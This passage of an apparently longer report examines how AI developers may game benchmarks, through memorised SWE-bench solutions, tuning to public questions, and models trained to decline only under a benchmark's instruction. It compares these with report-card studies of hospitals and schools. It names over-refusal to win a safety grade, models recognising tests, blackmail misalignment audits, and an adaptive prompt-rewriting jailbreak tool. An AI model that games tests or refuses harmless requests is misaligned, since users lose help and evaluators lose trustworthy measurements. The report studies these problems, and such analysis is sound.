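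Most of the tests in the index other than AA-Omniscience give no credit for declining to answer, a practice Kalai and colleagues criticize. OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz lists them, include the overall index but not AA-Omniscience. Customers who read only the launch page would therefore see a total that the hallucination rate affects slightly, but not the rate itself.

### Why developers responded so differently

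All these developers faced the same public ranking, so publication alone can't explain why one reached 4% and another stayed near 60%. On FAR.AI's persuasion tests, Gemini got worse after publication while GPT and Claude improved, so the explanation isn't simply that Google is more sensitive to publicity.

A plausible reason is that the companies want to sell different things. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) conceded that attempts that might fail are useful in some work, such as writing new software. A company that sells agents for long coding or science projects may train its models to keep trying, which could also make them more likely to guess at factual questions. A company whose product usually has web search may also care less about what the model does without it. Kalai and colleagues would answer that grading on accuracy alone still rewards a guess whenever the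 search finds nothing. No developer has published an experiment showing how much either choice contributes.

The AA-Omniscience prompt says that declining is better than being wrong, which people rarely specify when they ask ordinary questions. A developer could also train a model to decline when given that instruction and guess otherwise, which would help it score well both on this test and on tests that grade only accuracy. Its published hallucination rate would be low and accurate for the test's conditions, but customers who left out the instruction could still get many invented answers.

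## What happens to scores when the test questions are hidden or replaced

Artificial Analysis keeps the AA-Omniscience questions private, so developers can't train their models on the answers. Many other tests have public questions, so a high score on one may partly reflect what the model has already seen. One way to check is to write new questions of the same kind and run the same models on them.

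Suppose models A and B both score 80% on a public test, and on new questions A scores 76% and B scores 66%. If the new questions are as hard as the old ones, tuning to the public test, deliberate or not, added 4 points to A's score and 14 to B's. If the new questions are 4 points harder for both models, tuning added nothing to A's score and 10 points to B's. Either way, B gained 10 points more than A, so the difference between two models' drops can be more informative than either drop alone.

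In symbols, a model's drop is t + d, where t is the part of its old score that came from tuning and d is the extra difficulty of the new questions for that model. The difference between the two drops is then

(t_B − t_A) + (d_B − d_A)

and it measures tuning only if the second bracket is zero. Often it isn't, because harder questions tend to cost weaker models more. A weak model that nobody tuned can then look just like a tuned one.

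### Kaggle, ImageNet and school maths

The early evidence was reassuring. On Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, competitors submit answers repeatedly and immediately see their score on one part of the test data. Their score on the other part decides the final ranking and stays hidden until the end, so anyone who had tuned to the visible score should drop in the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in more than 100 competitions and found little sign of this. The exceptions mostly involved small test sets or two parts that contained different kinds of data.

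In the same year, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues published *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. The team collected 10,000 new photographs following the original process, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had climbed the ranking by tuning their models to the old test, the later leaders' advantage should have shrunk on the new one.

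Most of the ImageNet drop seems to have come from harder photographs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced it largely to a statistical bias in how the team had matched the new photographs to the old ones. Correcting for the bias left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. So a careful team that tried to match the original test's difficulty missed by about 8 points.

These results apply only partly to language models. Kaggle competitors never saw the test answers, and researchers didn't normally train models on ImageNet's test photographs. But language models are trained on much of the web, which may include both the test questions and their answers.

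Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), most of them at Scale AI, tested whether models do worse on new questions than on public ones in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write about 1,200 new problems without using AI. They matched this set, GSM1k, to GSM8K, a popular public set of school maths problems, on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved the problems. The largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a later one. Several model families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

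The team also checked how readily each model could produce the text of GSM8K, a sign of having seen it. Models that did this more readily tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorisation is therefore likely part of the explanation, but it leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. Even the models with large drops could still solve many of the new problems.

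### Preparing for the type of question

A developer can raise a model's score on hidden questions by training it on the same type of question, such as multiple choice. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared more than 50 base models and found that those released after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation. They led by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and by more on GSM8K.

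Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions. The newer models' lead largely disappeared, which suggests that much of it had come from better preparation for this type of test. A retest in the style of GSM1k would not have revealed this, because the preparation helps just as much with new questions. They don't regard such preparation as cheating, but it makes comparisons misleading when one developer has done more of it than another.

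### The Intelligence Index in 2026

Artificial Analysis has been moving its Intelligence Index towards private tests. In September 2026 it doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, saying this would make it harder for labs to game the result (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It raised the share to 45% later that month and to 60% in late October, with version 5.

Some models' scores then fell sharply. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, dropped from 55 to 46, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from 45 to 32. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed near the top with 58. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, concludes that the new version removed points gained by optimising for public questions.

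The list of changes makes that hard to establish. Artificial Analysis gives these weights in its method notes:

| Test | Weight in version 4.3 | Weight in version 5 | Private questions or answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience (facts) | 15% | 15%, new edition | Yes |
| CritPt (physics) | 10% | 10%, harder selection | Yes |
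| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | – | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | 15% | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam, then HLE-Diamond | 10% | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 10% | 5% | No |
| GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR | 25% | – | No |

The whole rise in the private share comes from one test, FrontierCode 2.0, in which a model changes the code of real open-source projects. If the two Chinese models' scores on public tests were inflated, they should have done especially badly on its hidden questions. According to IT之家, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Kimi 25.5%, about level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode, which added to its lead over the two Chinese models, but their scores give no particular reason to suspect them of cheating.

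Two of the widest gaps were on public tests. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. The test has a weight of 10%, so this gap accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between their overall scores. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34%, 29 points behind the best model, GPT-6 Astra. That test could account for at most 4.4 points of Kimi's overall gap to any other model. Kimi led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public. Tuning to older public tests could still explain some of these results, because a newly published test works like a hidden one until developers have had time to train on it. Kimi may also be weaker at science.

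Harder tests can also spread models further apart without any tuning. The clearest evidence comes from models that Artificial Analysis ran at several effort settings, because every setting uses the same trained model, which has seen the same public questions. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's effort settings grew from 20 points to 29 in the new version, and GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled to 20.

Multiplying the old gaps between models by the same factors, 1.45 and 2, gives an estimate of what harder tests alone might do. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had been 13 points behind the leader, so its estimated new gap is 19 to 26 points, and it was actually 26 behind Opus 5.5. Kimi had been 3 points behind, so its estimated gap is 4 to 6, but it was actually 12 behind. The new tests' difficulty could therefore explain all of DeepSeek's fall but only part of Kimi's. The estimate is crude because extra effort may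 help more with some tasks than others.

The changed weights make the comparison even less reliable, since a model can lose points on the index without doing worse on any test. Artificial Analysis also redesigned the index to bring its tasks closer to real work, and it had already dropped one science test because the leading models were scoring near the maximum. Stanford HAI observes that models now approach top scores within months on tests meant to stay hard for years.

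A cleaner comparison would use public and private tasks from the same benchmark. For AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis runs 657 tasks that it and the software company Zapier keep private. Publishing scores on those tasks beside scores on the public ones would allow a comparison that the weights don't affect, although someone would still have to check that the two sets are equally hard.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

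In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming tests, and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI had built the test in 2024 from 500 real faults in open-source software. A model gets a description of each fault and must change the code so that it passes a set of automatic checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to flawed checks and to models having already seen the solutions.

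At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the 500 tasks in the full test. In one task, the checks call a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. A model that solved every task except the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

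GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months. Some may have been lucky guesses, so 6.2 points is the most that prior knowledge of those tasks could have added.

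OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task to see what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini did so for one task from little more than its ID. OpenAI competes with the makers of Claude and Gemini, but it found the problem in its own model too. Epoch AI, a research group that also runs the test, labels it "Flawed".

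This is good evidence that publication made the score less reliable, but the contamination may have been accidental, since many developers train on open-source code. OpenAI also didn't test the models on matched new tasks, so the number of points each one gained from contamination is unknown. For now, it recommends SWE-bench Pro, which is also partly public. When OpenAI questioned models the same way about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder signs of memorization, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

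SWE-bench Verified measures programming ability, but errors in its scores also matter for safety, because OpenAI tracks progress in programming under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dealing with dangerous abilities. A model that remembers the answers looks more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is, while a faulty test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable and less dangerous.

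### AILuminate

Developers of safety tests can hide their questions too, but many have published at least some of them. When Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026, it combined four public tests with one of its own. The index measures whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

The industry consortium MLCommons chose a more secretive design for AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to requests involving 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad financial advice. MLCommons drew the test's 24,000 prompts at random from one pool and divided them equally into a practice set and a confidential official set (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Developers can ask for the practice set, and anyone can download a tenth of it. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set to look for signs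 that a model has learned the old ones.

The judge is secret as well. Several AI models together decide whether each answer breaks the rules, and MLCommons doesn't disclose which models they are or how it combines their verdicts. A developer with a copy of the judge could use it to check every answer and block the ones it flags. The chatbot would then get a perfect score, even though any harmful answers the judge misses would still reach users.

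MLCommons bases its grades and public reports on the official set, so a developer can't turn a good practice score into an official grade. Ghosh and colleagues want readers to treat a grade as a measurement of one system on the listed hazards, and stress that no test can guarantee safety. The five grades run from Poor to Excellent. For an Excellent, no more than 0.1% of a system's answers can break the rules. The other four grades depend on how the system compares with a reference built from two of the safest small open models.

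Nobody appears to have published a retest like GSM1k for a safety benchmark. The closest evidence is Anthropic's finding that training on scenarios resembling its blackmail test did not lower misalignment on audits it had kept out of training. However, that finding comes from one company and compares two different tests.

AILuminate could provide a much better comparison because its practice and official prompts are random draws from one pool, so the two sets should be almost equally hard. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of practice answers and 2% of official ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, chance would typically move the difference by about 0.16 percentage points, so a one-point gap would be strong evidence that the developer had tuned the model to the practice prompts. With 500 prompts in each set, chance would typically move it by about 0.8 points, and the same gap would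 be weak evidence. Many safety tests are too small for a retest to detect tuning in a model that rarely fails.

If both rates fell together, the model might have become safer, or the developer might have trained it for this type of test.

### What a developer can do without seeing the questions

A developer can learn how to pass part of AILuminate from its published rules. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, an answer passes if it includes a warning that the advice may be unreliable and that the user should consult a professional. The judge is not supposed to consider whether the advice is right. A model that makes up a medicine dose and adds "ask your doctor" would therefore pass, and a developer could train a model to add such warnings without seeing any official prompts. Ghosh and colleagues do list inaccurate medical advice among the things the test leaves out.

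Refusing everything would work even better, as it would on FAR.AI's leaderboard. All the prompts are designed to draw out bad answers, so a chatbot that refused every request, including harmless ones, would earn a grade of Excellent.

Hidden questions don't stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and releasing the one with the best score, as Meta apparently did on Chatbot Arena, where the voters' requests were new every day. They also don't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. The questions may not stay hidden for long. MLCommons tested some systems over the internet, through the developers' own services, so a developer that logs incoming requests has a copy of the prompts. The developer might not be able to pick them out from ordinary traffic, and if it does, the reserve prompts offer some protection.

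A fixed list of prompts, hidden or not, also can't test how a model responds to attackers who adapt. In an early study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval built a tool that keeps rewriting a prompt until a model complies. Its prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Ghosh and colleagues accept that an expert who adapts to a particular model would get far more harmful answers than AILuminate's score suggests.

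### The price of secrecy

Anyone can check OpenAI's complaint about "get_annotation", because the task's description and tests are public. Nobody outside MLCommons and its partners can check AILuminate's official prompts in the same way. Such checks would be useful, because Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the judge the largest source of error they have observed. They built the judge to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it often flags harmless ones, and the resulting margin of error can cover several grades. The judge has the same bias when it scores the reference models, which makes the grades fairer only if it makes similar mistakes on every model.

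To find out why a chatbot got a Fair for suicide and self-harm, an outside researcher would need the prompts, the answers and the judge's verdicts. Without them, developers and critics can't easily show that a grade is too harsh or too generous. The people behind the test also include employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia, all of which build AI models. This is normal for an industry standard and brings in people who know the subject, but readers have to trust that nobody passes the official prompts to a colleague who trains models.

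MLCommons could avoid part of this problem by releasing each official prompt set, along with the judge's verdicts, when it replaces the set. It owns the prompts and has reserved the right to publish them. Outsiders could then find the faulty prompts, though a year late. MLCommons would have to leave out anything that would help people do harm, which may be a large part of a test about weapons and crime.

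The Fortress leaderboard is a compromise between the two approaches. Scale Labs has published 500 of its roughly 1,010 harmful prompts and ranks models on all of them. Researchers can check the public half for bad questions. If Scale Labs reported each model's score on each half, readers could see whether any developer's models do suspiciously well on the prompts it could have trained them on.

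## What publishing scores did in schools and hospitals

It is hard to tell what publication did by itself in the AI cases, because no one published some developers' scores while giving similar developers theirs in private. Researchers who study hospitals and schools have had better comparisons. In Wisconsin and Wales, officials or researchers compiled the scores whether or not they were published, and the main difference was whether the public could compare them. A Canadian trial randomised the date of publication. The scores carried no new formal reward or penalty in any of the three cases.

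### Public reports, private reports and no report

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative of employers in Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care for their staff, published a safety report on 24 local hospitals. It rated each one as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected on deaths and complications in areas such as heart care and childbirth. The report listed the best hospitals first and highlighted them with a colour band. It went out with the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to their employees' homes.

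Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler used the report for an experiment, described in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003). They randomly assigned the other 98 general hospitals in Wisconsin to receive either a private report on their own results or no report. About nine months later, they asked all the hospitals what they were doing to improve. Their follow-up paper, *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), covers the results after two years. Childbirth ratings offer the best test because they varied most between hospitals.

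| Type of report | Efforts to improve childbirth care, out of 7 | Low scorers working to reduce haemorrhage | Low scorers still rated low after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.4 | 88% | 1 of 8 |
| Private | 2.5 | 27% | 10 of 15 |
| None | 2.0 | 9% | 7 of 12 |

The hospitals considered haemorrhage after delivery a major cause of low childbirth scores. Low scorers with a private report knew as much about their own results as those in the public report, but far fewer did anything about it. Luck can't explain why nearly all the low scorers in the public report recovered and most of the others didn't. Some hospitals score low because of bad luck and recover without any effort, but that applies to all three groups.

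The numbers are small, though. If two more of the eight hospitals had stayed low, the gap between the public and private groups could easily have been due to chance. In another analysis, which covered all the hospitals and adjusted for their size, the two groups improved about equally, and both improved more than the hospitals with no report. Hibbard and colleagues also reported this analysis without one large hospital, the only one in the public group whose rating had fallen. The public group improved more than the private group only when that hospital was left out, so this result is fragile.

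The public report covered the hospitals in the Alliance's area, not a random selection, and employers there may already have made those hospitals more attentive to quality. However, the three groups of hospitals started out with similar sizes and ratings.

Some of the gain may also have come from hospitals recording complications differently, since the ratings were based on their own discharge records. When Hibbard and colleagues asked the hospitals in the public report how their scores would rise, 62% mentioned quality work and 15% expected the rise to come only from changes in coding. Hospitals whose ratings improved had reported an average of 5.7 of the seven childbirth efforts, compared with 2.6 for those whose ratings stayed the same. That suggests much of the improvement was real, though nobody checked patients' charts.

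### Reputation without lost customers

The hospitals in the public report don't seem to have lost patients because of it. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays in the year before and the year after publication and found no shift away from low-rated hospitals. Among people who had seen the report, only 4% used it to choose or recommend a hospital in the first months, and 10% over two years.

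Before publication, 40% of people surveyed could name a lower-rated hospital when asked which hospitals made more errors. Shortly afterwards, 63% of those who had come across the report could. Managers of low-scoring hospitals had correctly expected the report to hurt their hospitals' public image but not their market share.

So the hospitals apparently worked to protect their reputation, even though they faced no formal penalty and no visible loss of business. Reputation does have some financial value, since it helps a hospital recruit doctors and attract donations, which averaged $250,000 a year for hospitals in the area. Patients may have stayed because switching was hard. More than 85% of local doctors belonged to groups tied to a particular hospital, so changing hospitals usually meant changing doctors.

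### A randomised trial with much weaker effects

*Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009) describes EFFECT, a larger and better randomised study in Ontario. The researchers assigned 86 hospital corporations to have their results published in either January 2004 or September 2005. The results covered 12 measures of heart attack care, such as whether patients got aspirin within six hours of arrival, and six measures of heart failure care.

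The team measured care again between the two dates. The early group had gone from giving 57.4% of the recommended heart attack care to 65.6%, and the delayed group from 56.5% to 63.6%. After adjustment, the early group's advantage was 1.5 percentage points for heart attack care (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.1) and 0.6 points for heart failure care. Two of the 18 separate measures improved significantly more in the early group, and chance alone would produce about one significant difference.

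Part of the explanation is that the delayed hospitals also saw the publicity. The early results led to 103 television, radio and newspaper stories, and several delayed hospitals began making improvements before seeing their own figures. In a survey, 73% of early hospitals and 47% of delayed ones said they had started work on heart attack care in response to the early report. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit that both groups shared.

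The report card was also weaker than Wisconsin's in some ways. It described patients treated three to five years earlier. Hospitals worked on different measures, which made a change in the average hard to detect. Tu and colleagues had told the hospitals that follow-up results would be shared with them, whereas the Wisconsin hospitals expected another public report, which was never published. But the Ontario team sent its own nurses to read patients' charts, so hospitals couldn't raise their scores through coding. If coding explains part of the Wisconsin gain, the Ontario result is closer to the true effect on care.

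Ontario's design is better than Wisconsin's at ruling out differences between the groups but worse at isolating the effect of publication. The early hospitals received their own results and the publicity together, while the delayed hospitals got no results of their own until after the follow-up period. Even a large effect therefore wouldn't have shown how much publicity adds to private feedback.

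In the trial's follow-up period, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack were 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group, although Tu and colleagues never published hospitals' death rates. If the difference was real, it would be the reverse of Goodhart's law, because the published measures barely changed while the outcome that matters to patients improved. The team suggests that many local changes together reduced deaths. For example, ten early hospitals began letting emergency doctors give clot-dissolving drugs without first consulting a specialist. But deaths were one of many secondary outcomes, and the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 4.9 points, so the difference may well be due to chance.

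### When Wales stopped publishing

From 1992 to 2001, the government published each secondary school's exam results in England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into league tables. The most important figure was the share of pupils who got at least five good passes in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. In July 2001 the new Welsh government stopped publishing the tables. Pupils still took GCSEs, inspectors still visited schools, and local authorities still collected each school's results.

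*A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) compared 193 Welsh schools with 193 similar English ones. The share of pupils with five good passes rose from 46.4% to 54.7% in the English schools and from 49.8% to 54.6% in the Welsh schools, so the Welsh schools improved by about 3.5 points less. The gap was 3.4 points after adjusting for pupils' earlier test scores, spending and other differences. Welsh pupils also fell behind by a total of 1.92 GCSE grades each across all their subjects.

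In English schools, the published share of pupils with five good passes and the total of all grades moved by nearly the same amount, about a quarter of the standard deviation between schools. If schools had cared only about their ranking, they would have concentrated on pupils just below five good passes, and the published share would have risen much more than the total. The similar changes are good evidence against that kind of gaming, but they don't rule out teaching to the exam, because both measures come from the same exams.

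The gap was widest for schools whose pupils had the lowest earlier test scores, reaching 7.3 points in the share of pupils with five good passes. For schools in the highest quarter, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Burgess and colleagues again reported the main finding and the lack of any effect on top schools in the journal version of the study.

The study's main weakness is that it rests on a single policy change, so anything else that affected only one of the countries could distort the result. New vocational qualifications that counted towards the scores arrived in England in 2005 and in Wales in 2007. The gap in total grades closely fits those dates: it was near zero in 2004, peaked at 3.9 in 2006 and shrank to 2.0 by 2008. Burgess and colleagues reply that these qualifications supplied only 4.3% of the typical English pupil's points in 2006, and that schools whose pupils rarely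 took them had fallen behind too. The qualifications may have changed the size of the gap, but they probably don't explain all of it.

Parents' choices don't seem to explain the gap either, because it was no larger where schools had more competitors nearby. Burgess and colleagues think it more likely that Welsh schools no longer feared being named and shamed. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations and didn't measure what head teachers feared, but it agrees with what happened in Wisconsin.

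Without the tables, schools could also choose which results to publish. Of 17 secondary schools in Cardiff, 12 still published their share of pupils with five good passes, and the five that didn't had significantly worse results than the local average. Wales reversed its policy in 2011. According to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*, press coverage of the study contributed to that decision, though the university is describing its own researchers' influence.

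### Surgeons who turned patients away

Publishing a score can also lead people to improve it in ways that harm those it is meant to protect. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, first by hospital in New York and then by surgeon in both states. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but they could use only what was in the records, and a surgeon who examines a patient knows more than the records show.

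Suppose 100 people need the operation. Eighty are fairly healthy, and 1% of them die with the operation. The other 20 are very ill, and 10% of them die with the operation and 20% without it. A surgeon who operates on everyone loses 2.8 patients on average, a death rate of 2.8%. If the surgeon turns the very ill patients away, the surgeon's death rate drops to 1%, but an average of 4.8 of the 100 people die.

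*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) looked for this pattern in national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. It covered everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, including those who never had surgery, and compared the trend in New York and Pennsylvania with the trend elsewhere. The severity of illness among bypass patients in the two states, measured by their hospital costs in the previous year, fell by 2% to 5% relative to other states. Heart attack patients as a group showed no such change, so surgeons, or the doctors who referred patients to them, were probably choosing healthier people for surgery.

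The extra bypass operations that followed publication all went to people who hadn't been in hospital the year before, and their health did not measurably improve. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points. One benefit was that more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better on average. Dranove and colleagues still concluded in the 2003 journal version that outcomes had worsened overall, particularly for sicker patients.

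Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998), by contrast, found that New York's reports had greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues object that these studies counted only patients who had the operation, and so would miss anyone a surgeon turned away. The objection is serious, but both sides could be partly right, because surgeons may have become better at operating and choosier about whom they operated on. Dranove and colleagues' own study uses hospital costs in the previous year as a measure of illness, which is crude, and covers only the first few years. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said that the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates, but other surveys of doctors found little effect on decisions.

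Neither state tried a private version of its report. The Healthcare Economist blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) argues that surgeons have less reason to select patients when the figures are kept private. It concedes that selection by surgeons is hard to separate from patients' choice of surgeon.

### Stars backed by dismissal

England's health service combined publication with formal penalties. Every year from 2001 to 2005, each trust (the body that runs local hospitals or ambulances) received between zero and three stars (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). Managers of trusts that missed key targets risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) uses the rest of the United Kingdom for comparison, because it had neither the stars nor the direct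 sanctions.

Reported waiting times fell sharply. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

There was also far more evidence of gaming than in Wisconsin or Wales. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to get them under the limit. One sign was a spike in responses recorded at eight minutes, and similar bunching in a developer's safety scores would look suspicious. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards the target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The University of Bristol's *The success of 'naming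 and shaming'* adds that hospitals prioritised patients close to the waiting limit over those who had waited much less.

Patient surveys served as something like a held-out test. In 2004/05 hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of the patients surveyed said so, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but the surveys suggest that waits did get shorter, though not nearly as short as the official figure implied.

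Stars, targets and the threat of dismissal arrived together, so nobody can say how much publication contributed. Nobody systematically audited the figures, and Bevan and Hood don't claim to know how much of the improvement was genuine. Sanctions alone don't explain the gaming, because New York's surgeons had reason to select their patients even without a star system.

### Why some reports had more effect

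A public score can have little effect if readers can't tell who is doing badly. *Public reporting of provider performance*, a review of earlier hospital and doctor ratings, found real but small effects. It suggests this was partly because most early reports labelled the large majority of providers "average". Wisconsin's report made the worst hospitals easy to spot, whereas Ontario's gave each hospital results on 18 measures of care, and a hospital could do well on some and badly on others.

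The people being measured also need to be able to change the result. When a Wisconsin programme published measures of doctors' care, physician groups improved on many of them, including cholesterol control and breast cancer screening. But the groups said they could act on only some of the measures, according to the Commonwealth Fund, which supported the research.

Agreement about the method seems to help but isn't essential. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) studied hospital report cards in 11 American communities and found that disputes over goals, methods and publication limited the effect of some. In the Madison area, however, managers of the publicly rated hospitals trusted the report least, rating its validity 2.1 out of 5 on average, yet their hospitals did the most to improve.

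### How far this carries over to AI

These studies make it more plausible that AI developers respond to published scores even when few customers switch. The results from Wales also fit the Stanford team's suspicion that rankings mostly influence the lowest-ranked companies, though xAI seems to be an exception.

Turning away very ill patients resembles making a model refuse harmless questions to raise its safety score, because in both cases the people left worse off aren't counted in the score.

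In other ways, AI developers have much more freedom than schools and hospitals did. A Wisconsin hospital couldn't leave its childbirth rating out of the Alliance's report, and schools don't set or mark their pupils' GCSE papers. A developer can also test 27 versions of a model and release the one with the best results, which has no equivalent for a hospital. Published AI scores will therefore probably rise faster than hospital ratings did, and more of the rise will probably come from something other than better quality.

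The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI either. Local non-profit hospitals and state schools face much less competition than AI companies do, and a customer can change models far more easily than a patient in Madison could change hospitals. Lost business could therefore matter more to AI companies than it did to hospitals and schools, and reputation could matter less.

A trial like Ontario's would be hard to run on AI companies, because there are only about a dozen large developers and all of them read each other's results. An outside tester could instead measure 20 faults in every developer's models, give each developer all 20 results, and publish ten chosen at random. If a retest with fresh questions a year later showed that the published faults had shrunk more than the unpublished ones, publication would be the likely reason. Developers might fix related faults together, which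 would make the effect look smaller than it is, but the comparison would still be better than any that now exists for AI.
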